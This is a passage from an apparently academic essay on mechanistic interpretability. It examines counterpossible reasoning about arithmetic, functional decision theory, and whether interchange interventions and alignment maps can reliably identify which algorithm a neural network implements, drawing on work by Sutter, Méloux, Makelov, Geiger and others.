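Jenny has more difficulty with the oracle reading, on which there is an algorithm that would solve the halting problem if given complete information about validity. He agrees that this reading gives the right answers, but objects that a standard textbook by Hartley Rogers introduces the subject through counterfactuals that do not mention such information. This objection concerns how people come to understand the theory, and it seems too weak to overturn the standard account. An oracle also works much like an intervention, since it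 supplies a component's answers from outside while the rest of the program runs as written. Someone who thinks that interventions avoid impossible suppositions could therefore accept every theorem in the field.

Jenny's positive proposal is more helpful because it replaces intuitions about closeness with a mathematical structure. Each "world" is a family of problems that count as decidable there, and the family includes every problem that reduces to one of its members. The actual world is the family of problems that really are decidable. The closest world where validity is decidable adds validity and every problem that reduces to it, including the halting problem but not arithmetical truth. Outright contradictions are not true in any of these worlds, so conditionals that begin with one remain vacuously true.

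Proofs about reducibility therefore determine which conditionals are true, and nobody has to judge which world is more similar to ours. The structure can't help with 7 + 4, because algorithms can settle every elementary sum and so the structure doesn't distinguish one sum from another. Wilson (2021), in *Counterpossible Reasoning in Physics*, looks for further examples outside mathematics, such as the question of what the world would be like if a false physical theory were true.

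### Changing one fact of arithmetic

Baron, Colyvan and Ripley (2017), in *How Mathematics Can Make a Difference*, describe a procedure for changing individual mathematical facts. We hold some facts fixed, change (or "twiddle") the one we are interested in, and see what follows. Their main example concerns North American cicadas that emerge every 13 or 17 years. A cicada with a prime-numbered life cycle rarely coincides with predators that have shorter cycles, which helps to explain why these cycles evolved. Baron and colleagues therefore want "if 13 also had the factors 2 and 6, these cicadas would not have 13-year life cycles" to be true. They want "if 12 also had the factors 5 and 7, these cicadas would not have 13-year life cycles" to be false, because the extra factors would only make a 12-year cycle worse than it already is.

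An argument from Williamson seems to rule out any such change. If 5 + 7 were 13, then 5 + 6 would be 12, and eleven more steps of the same kind would make 0 equal to 1. Baron and colleagues reply that this argument keeps too much of ordinary arithmetic fixed. If John had worn his blue jacket instead of his green one, it wouldn't follow that green is blue, because we would no longer assume that he wore the green one. Their procedure starts with the change and some portion of arithmetic. If the two contradict each other, we keep less of the arithmetic, until we have the largest portion that is consistent with the change. If several portions qualify, we pick the one that interests us.

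For the cicadas, they replace multiplication with multiplication*, which has the same results except that 2 times 6 is 13. They call this a "surgical strike" on the number 13. Kasirzadeh (2021), in *Counter Countermathematical Explanations*, shows how quickly the damage spreads. Writing ×* for the new operation:

2 ×* 6 = 13 and 2 ×* 3 = 6, so 2 ×* 2 ×* 3 = 13

3 ×* 4 = 12 and 2 ×* 2 = 4, so 2 ×* 2 ×* 3 = 12

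Hence 12 = 13. This contradiction arises only if we also assume that how we group three numbers doesn't affect their product, since a multiplication table with one altered entry is not contradictory by itself. Baron and colleagues could give up that assumption, but then they could not keep their claim that multiplication* preserves the theorems of ordinary multiplication apart from the disruption to 13. They also can't ignore the contradiction as a remote consequence, since deriving it uses only 2, 3, 4, 6, 12 and 13.

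Addition has the same problem. If addition* agrees with addition except that 7 plus 4 is 9, it breaks the rule that adding one more makes the sum one larger, since 7 plus 3 is still 10. The supposition that 7 + 4 is at most 9 leaves open whether the sum is 9, 8 or lower. A researcher replacing a stored sum in the network faces the same choice.

With this procedure, we must also decide how the change in arithmetic affects the physical world. Baron and colleagues hold fixed the match between numbers and the lengths of cicada life cycles in years, so if 13 were 2 times 6, a 13-year period would divide into two six-year halves. They let other matches between numbers and physical things break, because otherwise the change in arithmetic might alter the law of gravity, and then neither galaxies nor cicadas would exist.

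This choice causes more trouble for the adding network. If we hold fixed a match between the sum 7 + 4 and the activation that records the carry, lowering the sum changes the activation, so the network no longer registers a carry. If we instead hold fixed the weights and every multiplication and addition that the network performs on them, the activation stays the same, and the network registers a carry that isn't there. Our choice therefore settles whether the activation follows the sum, which is what we wanted to find out. Baron and colleagues say that they assume their counterfactuals are true and look for a procedure that gives that result. That is reasonable for cicadas, where biologists have independent grounds for the explanation, but a procedure chosen this way can't test whether a network is sensitive to a sum.

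Baron and colleagues also express their method as a causal model in which some variables stand for mathematical propositions. One variable is 1 if 13 and 17 share no factors with 2 and 3, and its rule depends on variables for "13 is prime" and "17 is prime". Setting it to 0 replaces that rule but leaves both numbers prime. The final variable, which represents whether cicadas evolve 13- and 17-year cycles, then also becomes 0. This is formally the same operation as setting Carry to 0. However, the rule for Carry is part of the column-addition algorithm, while Baron and colleagues wrote the rules for primes and cicadas themselves, as a deliberately simplified sketch.

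### Intervening on the output of a function

Decision theorists have proposed a similar intervention for agents. In *Functional Decision Theory*, Yudkowsky and Soares (2017) ask an agent to treat its decision as the output of a fixed mathematical function and to choose the output that would have the best results. They compare an agent and someone who predicts its behaviour to two calculators on opposite sides of the globe. If one calculator shows 7336 for 6288 + 1048, we can infer what the other will show for the same sum, although neither affects the other. They say that both displays "subjunctively depend" on the same function.

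Their main example is Newcomb's problem. A transparent box holds $1,000, and an opaque box holds either $1,000,000 or nothing. The agent may take both boxes or only the opaque one. A predictor who is right 99% of the time has already put $1,000,000 in the opaque box if she expected the agent to take only that box.

Causal decision theory intervenes on the physical act, which does not change the probability q that the opaque box is full. Taking one box is therefore worth $1,000,000q and taking both is worth $1,000,000q + $1,000, so taking both is better by $1,000 whatever q is. Functional decision theory intervenes on an earlier variable, the output of the decision function, which determines both the act and the prediction. *Functional Decision Theory in an Evolutionary Environment* (2020) describes this intervention as setting the output to a hypothetical value and updating everything that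 logically depends on it. If we set the output to "one box", the opaque box is probably full, and the expected payoff is 0.99 × $1,000,000 = $990,000. If we set it to "both", the opaque box is probably empty, and the expected payoff is 0.01 × $1,000,000 + $1,000 = $11,000.

Not every correlation counts as this kind of dependence. Yudkowsky and Soares imagine a lesion that causes both lung cancer and a love of smoking, in a world where smoking is harmless. The lesion does not contain a model of the agent's reasoning, so they draw no arrow from the decision function to the lesion, and the agent has no reason to avoid smoking.

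The procedure closely resembles patching an activation, but the two differ in what supports each step.

| Step | Patching an activation | Functional decision theory |
|---|---|---|
| List the variables | The network's code lists them | A modeller chooses them |
| Find what depends on what | The code gives a rule for every activation | A modeller judges what depends on the function's output |
| Change a value | A researcher overwrites a memory location | The agent supposes that the function returns something else |
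| Work out the effects | The computer runs the remaining operations | The agent follows the arrows in the modeller's graph |
| Check the result | Anyone can repeat the run | The function never returns the other output |

Network interventions and logical counterfactuals differ most in how we can find what depends on what. In a network, people can dispute whether an activation represents a carry, but not which later activations use it. There is no agreed procedure for constructing a graph of logical dependence. *Operationalizing FDT* defines an intervention on a logical variable given such a graph, which raises the question of what logical causality is. *Characterising Decision Theories with Mechanised Causal Graphs* (2023) likewise concludes that functional decision theory needs something like a formal theory of logical causality. *Cheating Death in Damascus*, which defends functional decision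 theory, acknowledges that fully specifying the theory requires non-trivial logical counterfactuals and a notion of similarity.

Kocurek, in *Counterpossibles, Functional Decision Theory, and Artificial Agents*, points out that scientists have methods for discovering causal structure but none for discovering which mathematical facts depend on which. Proofs often don't show this, because they run in both directions. We can prove that 11 − 7 is 4 from the fact that 7 + 4 is 11, or the other way round, but an arrow in a graph of dependencies must point only one way. Kocurek suggests that an agent could instead consider other interpretations of its words under which the supposition is true, and see what else would then be true. He adds that there are a vast number of possible interpretations and that people somehow consider only a few reasonable ones.

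### How far the supposition spreads

Even simple suppositions leave the shape of the graph unclear. If Fermat's Last Theorem were false, we would presumably still expect 2 + 2 to be 4 and any trivial rewording of the theorem to be false too. But we don't know whether a particular set of numbers would violate the theorem, or whether the supposition would only make many candidates a little more likely.

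The same uncertainty affects decisions. An agent that supposes it would defect in a Prisoner's Dilemma should also suppose that its exact copies would. It is less clear whether the supposition should extend to every agent that uses the same decision theory, or to every creature that reasons in a roughly similar way. If it extended to our distant ancestors, they might have betrayed one another and died out, leaving no humans for the agent to deal with. Most worked examples avoid the issue by including only exact copies of the agent and systems that have nothing in common with it.

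Some researchers in agent foundations would rather do without logical counterfactuals. They imagine a robot that learns its source code, takes action X, and still thinks it could have taken action Y.

One alternative is to deny that there is any fact about what would have happened. Before it acts, the robot doesn't know what it will do, so it can consider what follows from each action and choose accordingly. Once it knows that it takes X, everything follows from the supposition that it takes Y. On this view, the possibilities depend on the robot's ignorance, so an observer who has already run the code can't use the same conditionals to judge whether the robot chose well. Like logical uncertainty, these conditionals can't help us study the adding network once we know that 7 + 4 is 11.

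The other option is to say that if the robot had taken Y, its source code would have been different. This supposition is consistent, but it may describe a situation very unlike the actual one. Suppose a robot has learned over many trials that turning left always earns a larger reward. A robot whose program turns right after the same experience may exist only in a very strange world, where turning right happens to earn an enormous reward. The rewards in that world are a poor guide to what the actual robot should do. Similarly, if the adding network had answered 81, it would probably have had different weights, but then we would be describing a different network.

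Philosophers have suggested similar replacements for the supposition in functional decision theory. Schwarz asks why the agent shouldn't instead suppose that it is the kind of agent that chooses a certain action, which is a contingent matter. Kocurek similarly distinguishes two readings of "My decision algorithm returns Y". The sentence is impossible if "my decision algorithm" refers to the particular function the agent actually uses, but not if it refers to whatever function the agent might have used. Kocurek argues that the second reading is enough for most people, who don't know what algorithm they follow. It doesn't cover an artificial agent that has read its own code and holds that knowledge fixed, which is the kind of agent functional decision theory was meant for.

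### Whether the network would still be right

Despite these problems, the impossible supposition lets us ask whether a network would still be right if the correct answer were different, which we cannot ask with activation interventions. Removing the carry makes a column adder answer 27 + 64 wrongly, because the correct answer is still 91. If 7 + 4 had been 9, the correct answer would have been 89. A network that followed the sum would then have been right, while a table of memorised answers would still have contained 91 and been wrong. This is close to Nozick's question of whether a belief tracks the truth.

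To reach that verdict, we had to let the change in arithmetic affect the column adder while holding the table's contents fixed. We could defend the first choice by running the column adder on many sums and observing that its carry activation follows the digits. The second is harder to defend, because somebody presumably produced the table's training examples by doing the sums. If 7 + 4 had been 9, the example for 27 + 64 might have given 89 as the answer. The network with the table would then have memorised 89, and it too would have been right. Activation interventions don't raise this possibility, because they take the trained weights as given. But anyone who uses the impossible supposition to test for knowledge has to decide whether a network that learned the right answer from someone else's arithmetic tracks the arithmetic itself.

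## Whether every algorithm can be matched to every network

Overwriting an activation can show that a network uses a carry only if some networks would fail the test. Before anyone ran such tests on neural networks, philosophers faced a similar problem when they tried to define what makes a physical object, such as a brain, carry out a particular computation. Almost every object met the simplest definitions. As Shagrir recounts, Hilary Putnam argued in 1988 that every ordinary physical system implements every finite automaton, a machine with a limited number of states and fixed rules for moving between them. John Searle claimed in 1992 that the wall behind him implemented Wordstar, an early word processor.

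Claims like these depend on how we label physical states. Suppose a machine goes from state A to B and back to A, while a rock warming in the sun passes through three states, r1, r2 and r3. If we label r1 and r3 as A and r2 as B, the rock also goes from A to B and back to A. We could label its states in the same way to match the steps of adding 27 and 64.

Chalmers (1996), in *Does a Rock Implement Every Finite-State Automaton?*, replied that Putnam's argument fails because a proper definition of implementation also requires that the system would have gone through the right states if it had started differently or received another input. Nothing in the rock would have turned into "no carry" if the second number had been 62. Chalmers also required a separate physical part for each component of the computation's state.

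In *Counterfactuals cannot count*, Bishop (2002) defended the claim that every open system implements the trace of an automaton's run over a limited period, which is weaker than Putnam's claim. A trace is a record of the values that occurred in the run. For 27 + 64, those would be Carry = 1, Units = 1 and Leading = 9. An interchange intervention is a much stricter test than matching a trace, because it checks what happens when Carry takes a value that it did not have in the run. It therefore looks like the kind of evidence that Chalmers's reply requires.

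### A map for every algorithm

Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, proved that this evidence is worthless if researchers may use any alignment map. Under five assumptions, for any algorithm and any network that solve the same task, some alignment map makes the network pass every interchange test for that algorithm. Geiger and colleagues treat this theorem as a stronger version of the older argument from Putnam and Searle, since it applies even to definitions that require the right causal structure.

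The five assumptions are:

- The possible inputs can be put in a list, even an endless one. This holds for texts and digital images.
- No layer loses information about the input, so different inputs always produce different activations.
- From any layer, some setting of the activations leads to each possible output.
- The network is large enough to give every variable of the algorithm its own neuron, in the right order, with at least one neuron to spare in each layer.
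- The network gives the correct output for every input.

Sutter and colleagues prove that a transformer, the type of network behind most language models, satisfies the second assumption with probability one when its weights are random and its arithmetic is exact. They also ran 1.28 million inputs through a small trained network and found no two with the same activations. The hand-built network for the two-pairs task does violate the assumption, because its first layer computes only differences and so gives the same activations for a pair of 0s as for a pair of 1s.

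The idea of the proof is easiest to see in a network that has memorised all the two-digit sums. A test for carrying ought to reject such a network. We number the problems so that 27 + 64 is problem 1, 18 + 11 is problem 2 and 40 + 41 is problem 3. In some layer, each problem produces different activations. Our alignment map converts these activations into coordinates that each contain the problem's number. With two coordinates, the activations for problem 1 become (1, 1) and those for problem 2 become (2, 2). We can pair the first coordinate with Carry because the problem's number determines whether there is a carry.

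Copying the first coordinate from problem 2 into problem 1 gives (2, 1). No ordinary run has this description, so we can still choose which activations it stands for. Column addition predicts 81, because the source has no carry. We therefore let (2, 1) stand for activations very close to those for problem 3, whose answer is 81. We can't use exactly the same activations, because they already have the description (3, 3). A small enough change in the activations doesn't affect the network's answer, so when the run continues, the network answers 81.

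We can do the same for every other pair of problems. Each mixed description needs its own activations, and we never run out because there are uncountably many points around any given point but only countably many mixed descriptions. We then match the leftover activations to the leftover descriptions, which makes the map invertible. The full proof proceeds layer by layer and ensures that each layer's spare coordinates preserve the information that later variables depend on.

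The network passes every test for Carry without ever carrying a digit, because we did the column addition ourselves when we decided what (2, 1) would stand for.

Less plausible algorithms also pass the test. Let the variable Odd be 1 if the first number is odd and 0 if it is even. The algorithm returns the correct sum if Odd agrees with the first number, and 50 otherwise. In ordinary runs, it always adds correctly. But if we copy the value of Odd from 18 + 11 into 27 + 64, the algorithm returns 50, and we can choose a map that makes the network answer 50 too. With a free choice of map, we can get whichever answer we want, just as every answer was true on the closest-worlds account. Passing the test is therefore no evidence for any particular algorithm.

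### Networks that align with a task they cannot do

The theorem guarantees that a map exists but not that anyone can find it. To test whether ordinary training could find one, Sutter and colleagues replaced the rotation in distributed alignment search with a reversible neural network, which can bend the space of activations as well as rotate it.

They began with the two-pairs task, using a network with three layers of 16 neurons. Each object was a list of four random numbers. They trained the maps on 1.28 million interventions and tested them on 10,000 others. Accuracy for the two comparisons fell substantially in the third layer with rotations, but was nearly perfect in every layer with the reversible maps. The apparent difference between layers was therefore present only with rotations.

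They then tried networks with random weights, which cannot do the task and so violate the theorem's last assumption. With the most powerful map, the best of five runs still exceeded 80% accuracy, compared with about 50% for guessing.

The same thing happened with language models. In the indirect object identification task, a model reads that Juana and Kristi found a mango and that Kristi gave it to someone, and has to continue with "Juana". The proposed algorithm uses one internal variable to record whether the giver was named first or second, then outputs the other name. Sutter and colleagues looked for this variable in the middle layer of Pythia models with 31 million to 410 million weights.

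The algorithm aligned with models of all sizes at 100% accuracy while their weights were still random. After full training, the models with 31 million and 70 million weights still could not do the task, but the algorithm aligned with them too. These alignments were less accurate than those with the random versions. The largest model began to learn the task only around training step 3,000, but the most powerful maps scored almost perfectly at every stage, including before training. The accuracy of rotations followed the model's performance on the task more closely.

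Comparing the model's ordinary outputs with the algorithm's would have ruled out these matches, because a model that can't do the task disagrees with the algorithm even without an intervention. The formal definition of abstraction requires agreement on ordinary runs as well as runs with interventions, so by that definition the algorithm does not describe the 31-million-weight model. Interchange intervention accuracy does not detect this disagreement because it counts only runs with a swap, in which the map can supply the right answer. The experiments on these models therefore show a weakness in the score rather than the weakness in the definition that the theorem shows.

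Sutter and colleagues also tested networks that can do the task, where checking ordinary runs doesn't help. In another task, the network sees three pairs of objects and answers "yes" if the second pair matches and at least one of the others does. One algorithm first works out whether the first and second pairs both match and whether the second and third pairs both match, then answers "yes" if either is true. Another works out whether the second pair matches and whether the first or third pair matches, then answers "yes" if both are true. They trained networks to store the variables of one algorithm or the other in their second layer.

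Rotations usually identified the right algorithm. In networks trained on the first algorithm, that algorithm scored almost perfectly in the second layer, and the other scored about 0.75. In networks trained on the second, the first scored about 0.65. With reversible maps, both algorithms scored almost perfectly in both kinds of network. The researchers knew which algorithm each network used because they had trained it to use that one, but they could no longer identify it from the scores of this more powerful search.

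### The algorithm that would not align

For the two-pairs task, the reversible maps failed with the algorithm that stores the first object. Accuracy stayed around 50%, as it did with rotations, although the theorem suggests that a perfect map should exist.

To find out why, Sutter and colleagues measured accuracy on the training examples themselves. It never exceeded 55% with the usual 1.28 million examples, but was over 99% with only 1,000. The likely explanation is that the reversible network could memorise what to do with 1,000 interventions but was too small to represent the complicated map that the theorem describes.

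The trained network's activations probably made a working map harder to find. In the first layer, the closest activations for inputs that gave the same two comparisons were about 20 times closer together than the closest activations for inputs that gave different ones. The network still encoded the identity of the first object, but only through tiny differences in activation. One would expect this if later layers needed only the comparisons, so the failure is evidence about how the network works, even though, by the theorem, a better map would succeed.

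Geiger and colleagues write that Sutter and colleagues found suitable interventions strikingly difficult to identify, and could not even extract them from networks with several layers. The first-object result fits this description. But researchers can clearly find working maps in many networks. The maps for the two comparisons worked in all three layers of the small network, and those for the names worked in the middle of much deeper language models. Training the maps was sometimes difficult. Accuracy on the language models stayed low for a long time before suddenly rising, and the researchers found no good map in one of five separately trained copies of the largest model.

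### Eighty-five circuits in one small network

A network can also fit several algorithms without such elaborate maps. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) trained a network to compute "exclusive or", which is 1 when exactly one of two inputs is 1. The network had only two hidden layers of three neurons each, so they could check all, or nearly all, possible explanations.

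They first deleted parts of the network in every possible combination and checked whether the remainder, called a circuit, still gave the right answers. They found 85 circuits that did so perfectly. They then looked for ways to read each neuron in a circuit as a logic gate, such as "and" or "or", consistently with its activations. The circuits had an average of 535.8 such readings each, or about 45,500 in total.

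They also worked in the other direction, starting with two algorithms for "exclusive or" and searching for groups of neurons that behaved like the algorithms' variables under interchange interventions. They found perfectly accurate matches for both algorithms, 159 in total, counting only those that could not be extended to cover more activations.

These numbers are so high partly because the task is simple. Two binary inputs have only four combinations, apart from the noise the researchers added, so the tests impose few constraints. When the researchers trained networks to compute several logic gates at once, the number of explanations fell, though there was no clear further drop after four gates. Also, a piece of the network that passes the circuit test can do the job alone, but the whole network may not rely on it. Some of the rival explanations propose the same algorithm in different neurons,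 which may only mean that the network can run that algorithm in more than one place.

None of this resolves the problem that two different algorithms both passed the interchange test. Larger networks did not resolve it either. When the researchers widened the hidden layers from two to five neurons, the median number of matches per network in the second search rose from 8 to 3,700. Fewer than 2% of the networks had exactly one match.

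Méloux and colleagues ask whether an explanation needs to be unique. Physicists use two formulations of classical mechanics that refer to different underlying quantities but predict the same motion. If the goal is to predict and control a network, several explanations might be equally good. In these experiments, preferring the simplest explanation still left more than one.

### Control over a network that ignores the variable

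Geiger and colleagues argue that even the maps in the theorem give researchers useful control, because researchers can use them to make the network behave as if one variable of the algorithm had changed and the others had not. With the map for the network that memorised its sums, for example, we could remove the carry from any answer. On a widely held view of causal explanation, an explanation is good because it lets us control a system by changing one variable at a time. Geiger and colleagues are therefore inclined to say that the network does implement the algorithm.

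They acknowledge that many people will resist this conclusion, and they describe a circuit that shows why. It solves the two-pairs task with these variables:

- D1 is 1 if A1 equals A2, and 0 otherwise.
- D2 is the final answer, computed from all four inputs in one step.
- C copies D2.

D1 has no effect on the output, but an invertible map still turns this circuit into the usual algorithm, which compares the objects within each pair and then compares the results. The map sets B1 to D1, and sets B2 to 1 if D1 equals D2 and to 0 otherwise. B2 then records whether the second pair matches. If the second pair matches, the answer is "yes" exactly when the first pair does too, so D1 equals D2. If the second pair doesn't match, the answer is "yes" exactly when the first pair doesn't match either, so D1 and D2 differ.

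In the input (1, 0, 1, 1), only the second pair matches. D1 and D2 are both 0, so B1 is 0, B2 is 1 and the output is 0. To set B1 to 1 while keeping B2 at 1, we must change both D1 and D2 to 1. The output then changes to 1, as the algorithm predicts. But it changes only because we overwrite D2, which already contained the answer. If we had overwritten D1 alone, the output would have stayed at 0.

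To make this change for every input, we give D1 the constant value 1 and give D2 a new rule that checks whether A3 equals A4. (Geiger and colleagues describe these replacements as setting B1 to 0, but the replacements set it to 1.) The intervention on the algorithm replaces one rule, whereas the matching operation on the circuit replaces two, and one of the new rules carries out part of the algorithm.

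An adding network could pass the test for a carry in the same way. Suppose it looks up the answer to 27 + 64 in a table, finds 91, and separately computes a carry flag that nothing later uses. If we call the flag c and the answer a, we can re-describe them as c and a − 10c, which here are 1 and 81. If we then copy in the flag from 18 + 11, which is 0, and leave the second number at 81, converting back to a gives 81 + 10 × 0 = 81, the answer to 27 + 64 without the carry. The same re-description works for every pair of problems, so this network would score 100% for Carry.

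This example is a bigger problem for the test than the theorem is, because the map is so simple. Interventions were supposed to identify idle activations, which probes can't do. Here, the intervention shows that the flag is idle only if "setting the carry" means changing the flag and leaving the stored answer alone.

### Predicting what happens with unfamiliar inputs

Geiger and colleagues don't think that control can explain why the one-step circuit seems different, because the map provides control over that circuit. They find it hard to see what more we could demand from an explanation of one fixed, fully specified behaviour. But people usually want to use an explanation to predict what a system will do in new situations.

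Their example is a child who succeeds at the two-pairs task with shapes and faces. If she uses the usual algorithm, we would expect her to handle a pair of arrows as soon as she can tell up from down. If she fails, we would conclude that she had not learned a general method, and that whatever we took to represent sameness represents at most the sameness of certain things.

Variables found inside language models can support predictions of this kind. In *Internal Causal Mechanisms Robustly Predict Language Model Out-of-Distribution Behaviors*, Huang, Tao and colleagues (2025) tried to predict whether Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a language model from Meta, would answer correctly. They used rotations to find variables on familiar inputs, then changed the inputs in ways that should not affect the task. One task was to determine whether an item's price falls between two dollar amounts. Replacing the dollar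 sign with a lira sign reduced the model's accuracy from 96% to 91%.

Their best method uses the unfamiliar lira prompt as the source and dollar prompts that the model has already answered correctly as bases. It copies the variable from the source into several bases and checks whether the model gives the answers that the algorithm predicts. If it does, the model has probably computed the variable properly, so the method predicts that the model's answer to the lira prompt is correct.

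The researchers scored each method by how often it ranked a correct answer above an incorrect one, so guessing would score 0.5. For prices in lira, copying the variable scored 0.856, while the model's confidence scored at most 0.631. When they changed the language of the names in the indirect object task, the scores were 0.997 and 0.767. Copying the variable did best in eight of the ten tests with altered inputs. It scored lower than confidence, 0.860 to 0.931, when the researchers lengthened the prompts in an instruction-following task.

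These results support the view that a variable found through interventions can remain useful beyond the inputs used to find it. They don't show that elaborate maps would do worse, because Huang and colleagues used only rotations. Some activations in early layers had high interchange accuracy but were poor predictors on altered inputs. The model probably computes these activations easily whether or not it goes on to answer correctly. Huang and colleagues suggest that when two candidates have similar interchange accuracy, researchers should prefer the one that predicts better.

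Sutter and colleagues tested elaborate maps on unfamiliar inputs. In their main experiment with language models, no sentence appeared in both the training and test sets, but the same names could appear in both. When they tested with different names, even the complex maps failed to align the algorithm with the 410-million-weight model with random weights. A reversible map still aligned the algorithm perfectly with the trained model, and a rotation aligned it fairly well. Changing the names therefore distinguished a network that could do the task from one that could not, which the original test did not do.

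### Who decides which inputs are new

The theorem covers every input on the list, including those that nobody has tried. If the list contains every possible text, some map matches the algorithm to the network on all of them, so that map would never fail on a new text. Requiring a map to work on new inputs therefore cannot rule out that map. The requirement restricts how researchers may obtain a map, by making them fix it after seeing only some of the inputs.

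This restriction is justified because the theorem's proof uses the algorithm's prediction to determine what each mixed description stands for, much as Sofia judged Omar's actions by their results. If a researcher instead fixes the map before trying new inputs, the network's behaviour can prove the researcher wrong.

Researchers still have to choose which inputs count as new. The random language model passed when only the sentences were new and failed when the names were new as well. One reason to prefer the second test is that a map could memorise how to handle a limited set of names. But a powerful enough map, trained on enough names, might learn to compare any two names, because the random model's activations still contain them. Something like this probably happened with the random networks in the two-pairs task, where accuracy exceeded 80% even though the test objects were new lists of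 random numbers. The map had apparently learned to compare objects in general, which the network itself could not do.

A comparison with a random network helps separate what the map has learned from what the network has learned. If the trained network needs a much simpler map, or many fewer examples, the network is probably doing more of the computation. Sutter and colleagues found that simpler maps became sufficient as the language model trained. They also note that researchers had a similar argument about probes, since a powerful probe can learn a task that the network itself has not learned. Proposed solutions included testing how much a probe could memorise and measuring its complexity, but none settled how complex a probe should be.

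So requiring generalisation is more principled than simply preferring certain maps, but the requirement depends on what we want to predict. Someone who wants to know how a model will handle prices in lira has a reason to test it on lira, and may not care how it handles other currencies. Geiger and colleagues accept this dependence because they think a good explanation suits the purposes of the people who use it. It is less welcome to anyone who hoped there was a fact, independent of what we want to predict, about which algorithm a network runs.

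The requirement can achieve little when the task is closed, as the adding network with the idle flag shows. We could work out the rule a − 10c from a few problems, and it would give the right prediction for all 8,100. A problem such as 127 + 64 might reveal that the network was using a table, but a network built for two-digit numbers can't take it as input. The match generalises to every problem the network can take, even though the network never uses its carry.

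## Whether limiting the search to linear directions excludes false findings

The maps that match any network to any algorithm have to be complex and non-linear. An obvious remedy is to allow only linear maps, in which each new coordinate is a weighted sum of the original activations. In *Programmable Semantic Interventions*, Muratore and Mathis (2026) use only linear maps on tasks that include the carry in two-digit addition, because they think a successful match is weaker evidence when the map can be non-linear.

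The linear representation hypothesis, a common belief about how networks store information, gives the rule some support. According to the hypothesis, a network stores each feature along its own direction, or small set of directions, in the space of activations. These directions need not line up with single neurons, as in the small network that stored its two inputs at 20 degrees to its neurons. If the hypothesis is true, a linear search can find every feature a network has. But to exclude false findings, researchers need every direction the search finds to be a feature of the network, and the hypothesis doesn't imply that.

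Some linear maps also allow more false findings than others. The re-description that made an unused carry flag look useful was linear, since a − 10c is a weighted sum of the stored answer a and the flag c. Rotations are more restrictive because they preserve lengths and angles. Suppose the base is 27 + 64 and the source is 20 + 71. Both answers are 91, but the flag is 1 in the base and 0 in the source. Column addition predicts that copying the carry from the source into the base will give 81. If we copy a single rotated coordinate, tilted from the flag towards the stored answer by an angle θ, the stored answer falls by sin θ × cos θ. This is at most 0.5, so no rotation can produce the drop of 10 needed for this false match.

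### Joining an idle direction to a dormant one

*Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (Makelov, Lange and Nanda, 2023) showed that rotations can produce false matches of a different kind. Its simplest example is a network that outputs its own input, x. The network computes three activations, h1 = x, h2 = 0 and h3 = x, and outputs 2·h2 + h3. The output does not depend on h1. Changing h2 would change the output, but h2 is 0 for every input, so only h3 passes the input on.

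With 1 as the base input and 5 as the source, the activations are (1, 0, 1) and (5, 0, 5). Copying h3 changes the output to 5, as it should, while copying h1 or h2 alone leaves it at 1. But copying along the direction halfway between h1 and h2 also changes the output to 5. The two runs differ by 4 in h1 and by 0 in h2, so this copy adds 2 to each. The activations become (3, 2, 1) and the output is 2·2 + 1 = 5. Copying would give the same output if the network stored its input along that halfway direction.

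Makelov and colleagues call h1 disconnected and h2 dormant. The halfway direction seems to meet Harding's first two conditions for representation, because its value varies with the input and changing it changes the output. However, the information comes entirely from h1 and the effect entirely from h2, and the network never connects them.

Makelov and colleagues found the same pattern in GPT-2 Small, an early OpenAI language model, on the indirect object identification task, where the right answer is the name that appears only once in the sentence. Earlier work had found that parts of layers 7 and 8 record whether the repeated name came first or second, and that later layers use this to pick the other name. One block of neurons in layer 8 seemed to contribute almost nothing. They used distributed alignment search to look for information about the repeated name's position in that block and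 in the residual stream, the running total to which each layer adds its output.

The score for each swap is the percentage by which it reduced the model's preference for the right name, measured in log-odds. A score above 100% means the model on average prefers the wrong name, as it should after a successful swap.

| What they copied | Block of neurons | Residual stream |
|---|---|---|
| All the activations | −8% | 123.6% |
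| The learned direction | 46.7% | 140.7% |
| The learned direction without its idle part | 13.5% | 127.5% |
| The idle part alone | 0% | 13.9% |

In the block of neurons, the idle part of a direction is the part that the block's output weights map to zero. These weights turn 3,072 activations into 768 numbers, so at least three quarters of the dimensions have no effect on the output. The learned direction did not work without its idle part, although that part had no effect alone. In the residual stream, Makelov and colleagues defined the idle part as the part that has no effect on three important later components, and removing it made little difference. They concluded that the direction in the residual stream is a faithful representation and the one in the block is an illusion.

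The block might instead contain two genuine signals that normally cancel. Copying one of them would then have an effect even though copying the whole block does nothing. Makelov and colleagues think this unlikely, partly because they still found such a direction, with an even stronger effect, after replacing the block's weights with random numbers. They also argue that similar directions probably exist in every block of neurons between two parts of a model that communicate through the residual stream. It would be surprising if all those blocks took part in the task.

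### Whether it is an illusion

The five researchers who developed distributed alignment search and two colleagues responded in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments* (Wu, Geiger and colleagues, 2024). They regard these directions as facts about how networks represent things, and they object to the test that removes a direction's idle part. In the three-activation network, even the direction of h3 has an idle part, because raising h3 by 2 and lowering h2 by 1 leaves the output unchanged. Without that part, the direction becomes (0, 0.4, 0.2), and a swap using it gives an output of 1.8 instead of 5, so the one direction that everybody considers genuine keeps only 20% of its effect.

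This result depends on how we scale the part that remains. Wu and colleagues write that stretching it back to length 1 would make the failure worse, but it restores the full output of 5. Their conclusion still holds because the halfway direction behaves the same way, giving 2.6 without the stretching and 5 with it. In this network, either both directions pass the test or both fail, because there is only one output and removing the idle part from either direction leaves the same line. GPT-2's block has 768 outputs, so the test has more directions to distinguish.

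Wu and colleagues also argue, more generally, that later layers need not respond to all the variation that earlier layers produce in the activations, so a faithful representation can easily include a part that has no effect on them. They add that the small network has more than one correct description, much as x − x + x copies x in two ways. Makelov and colleagues accept this about their toy example, where a suitable rotation gives the halfway direction the role of h3. But they argue that in a real model, a similar rotation would have to mix the activations of parts that do different jobs, which would make the explanation less natural.

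The two groups also disagree about the GPT-2 experiment. The direction in the block reduced the model's preference by 46.7% but changed the predicted name in only 4.2% of cases. Wu and colleagues interpret this as a failure to find anything. They note that if a model gives the right name a probability of 0.505 and a swap lowers this to 0.5025, the preference falls by about 50% although the model still predicts that name. Makelov and colleagues had argued that models often spread a signal over several components, and that three components with this much influence would together change the prediction.

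Wu and colleagues are right that a researcher who relied on interchange intervention accuracy would have rejected this direction. But their criticism does not explain why copying one direction in the block had a substantial effect even though copying the whole block had almost none.

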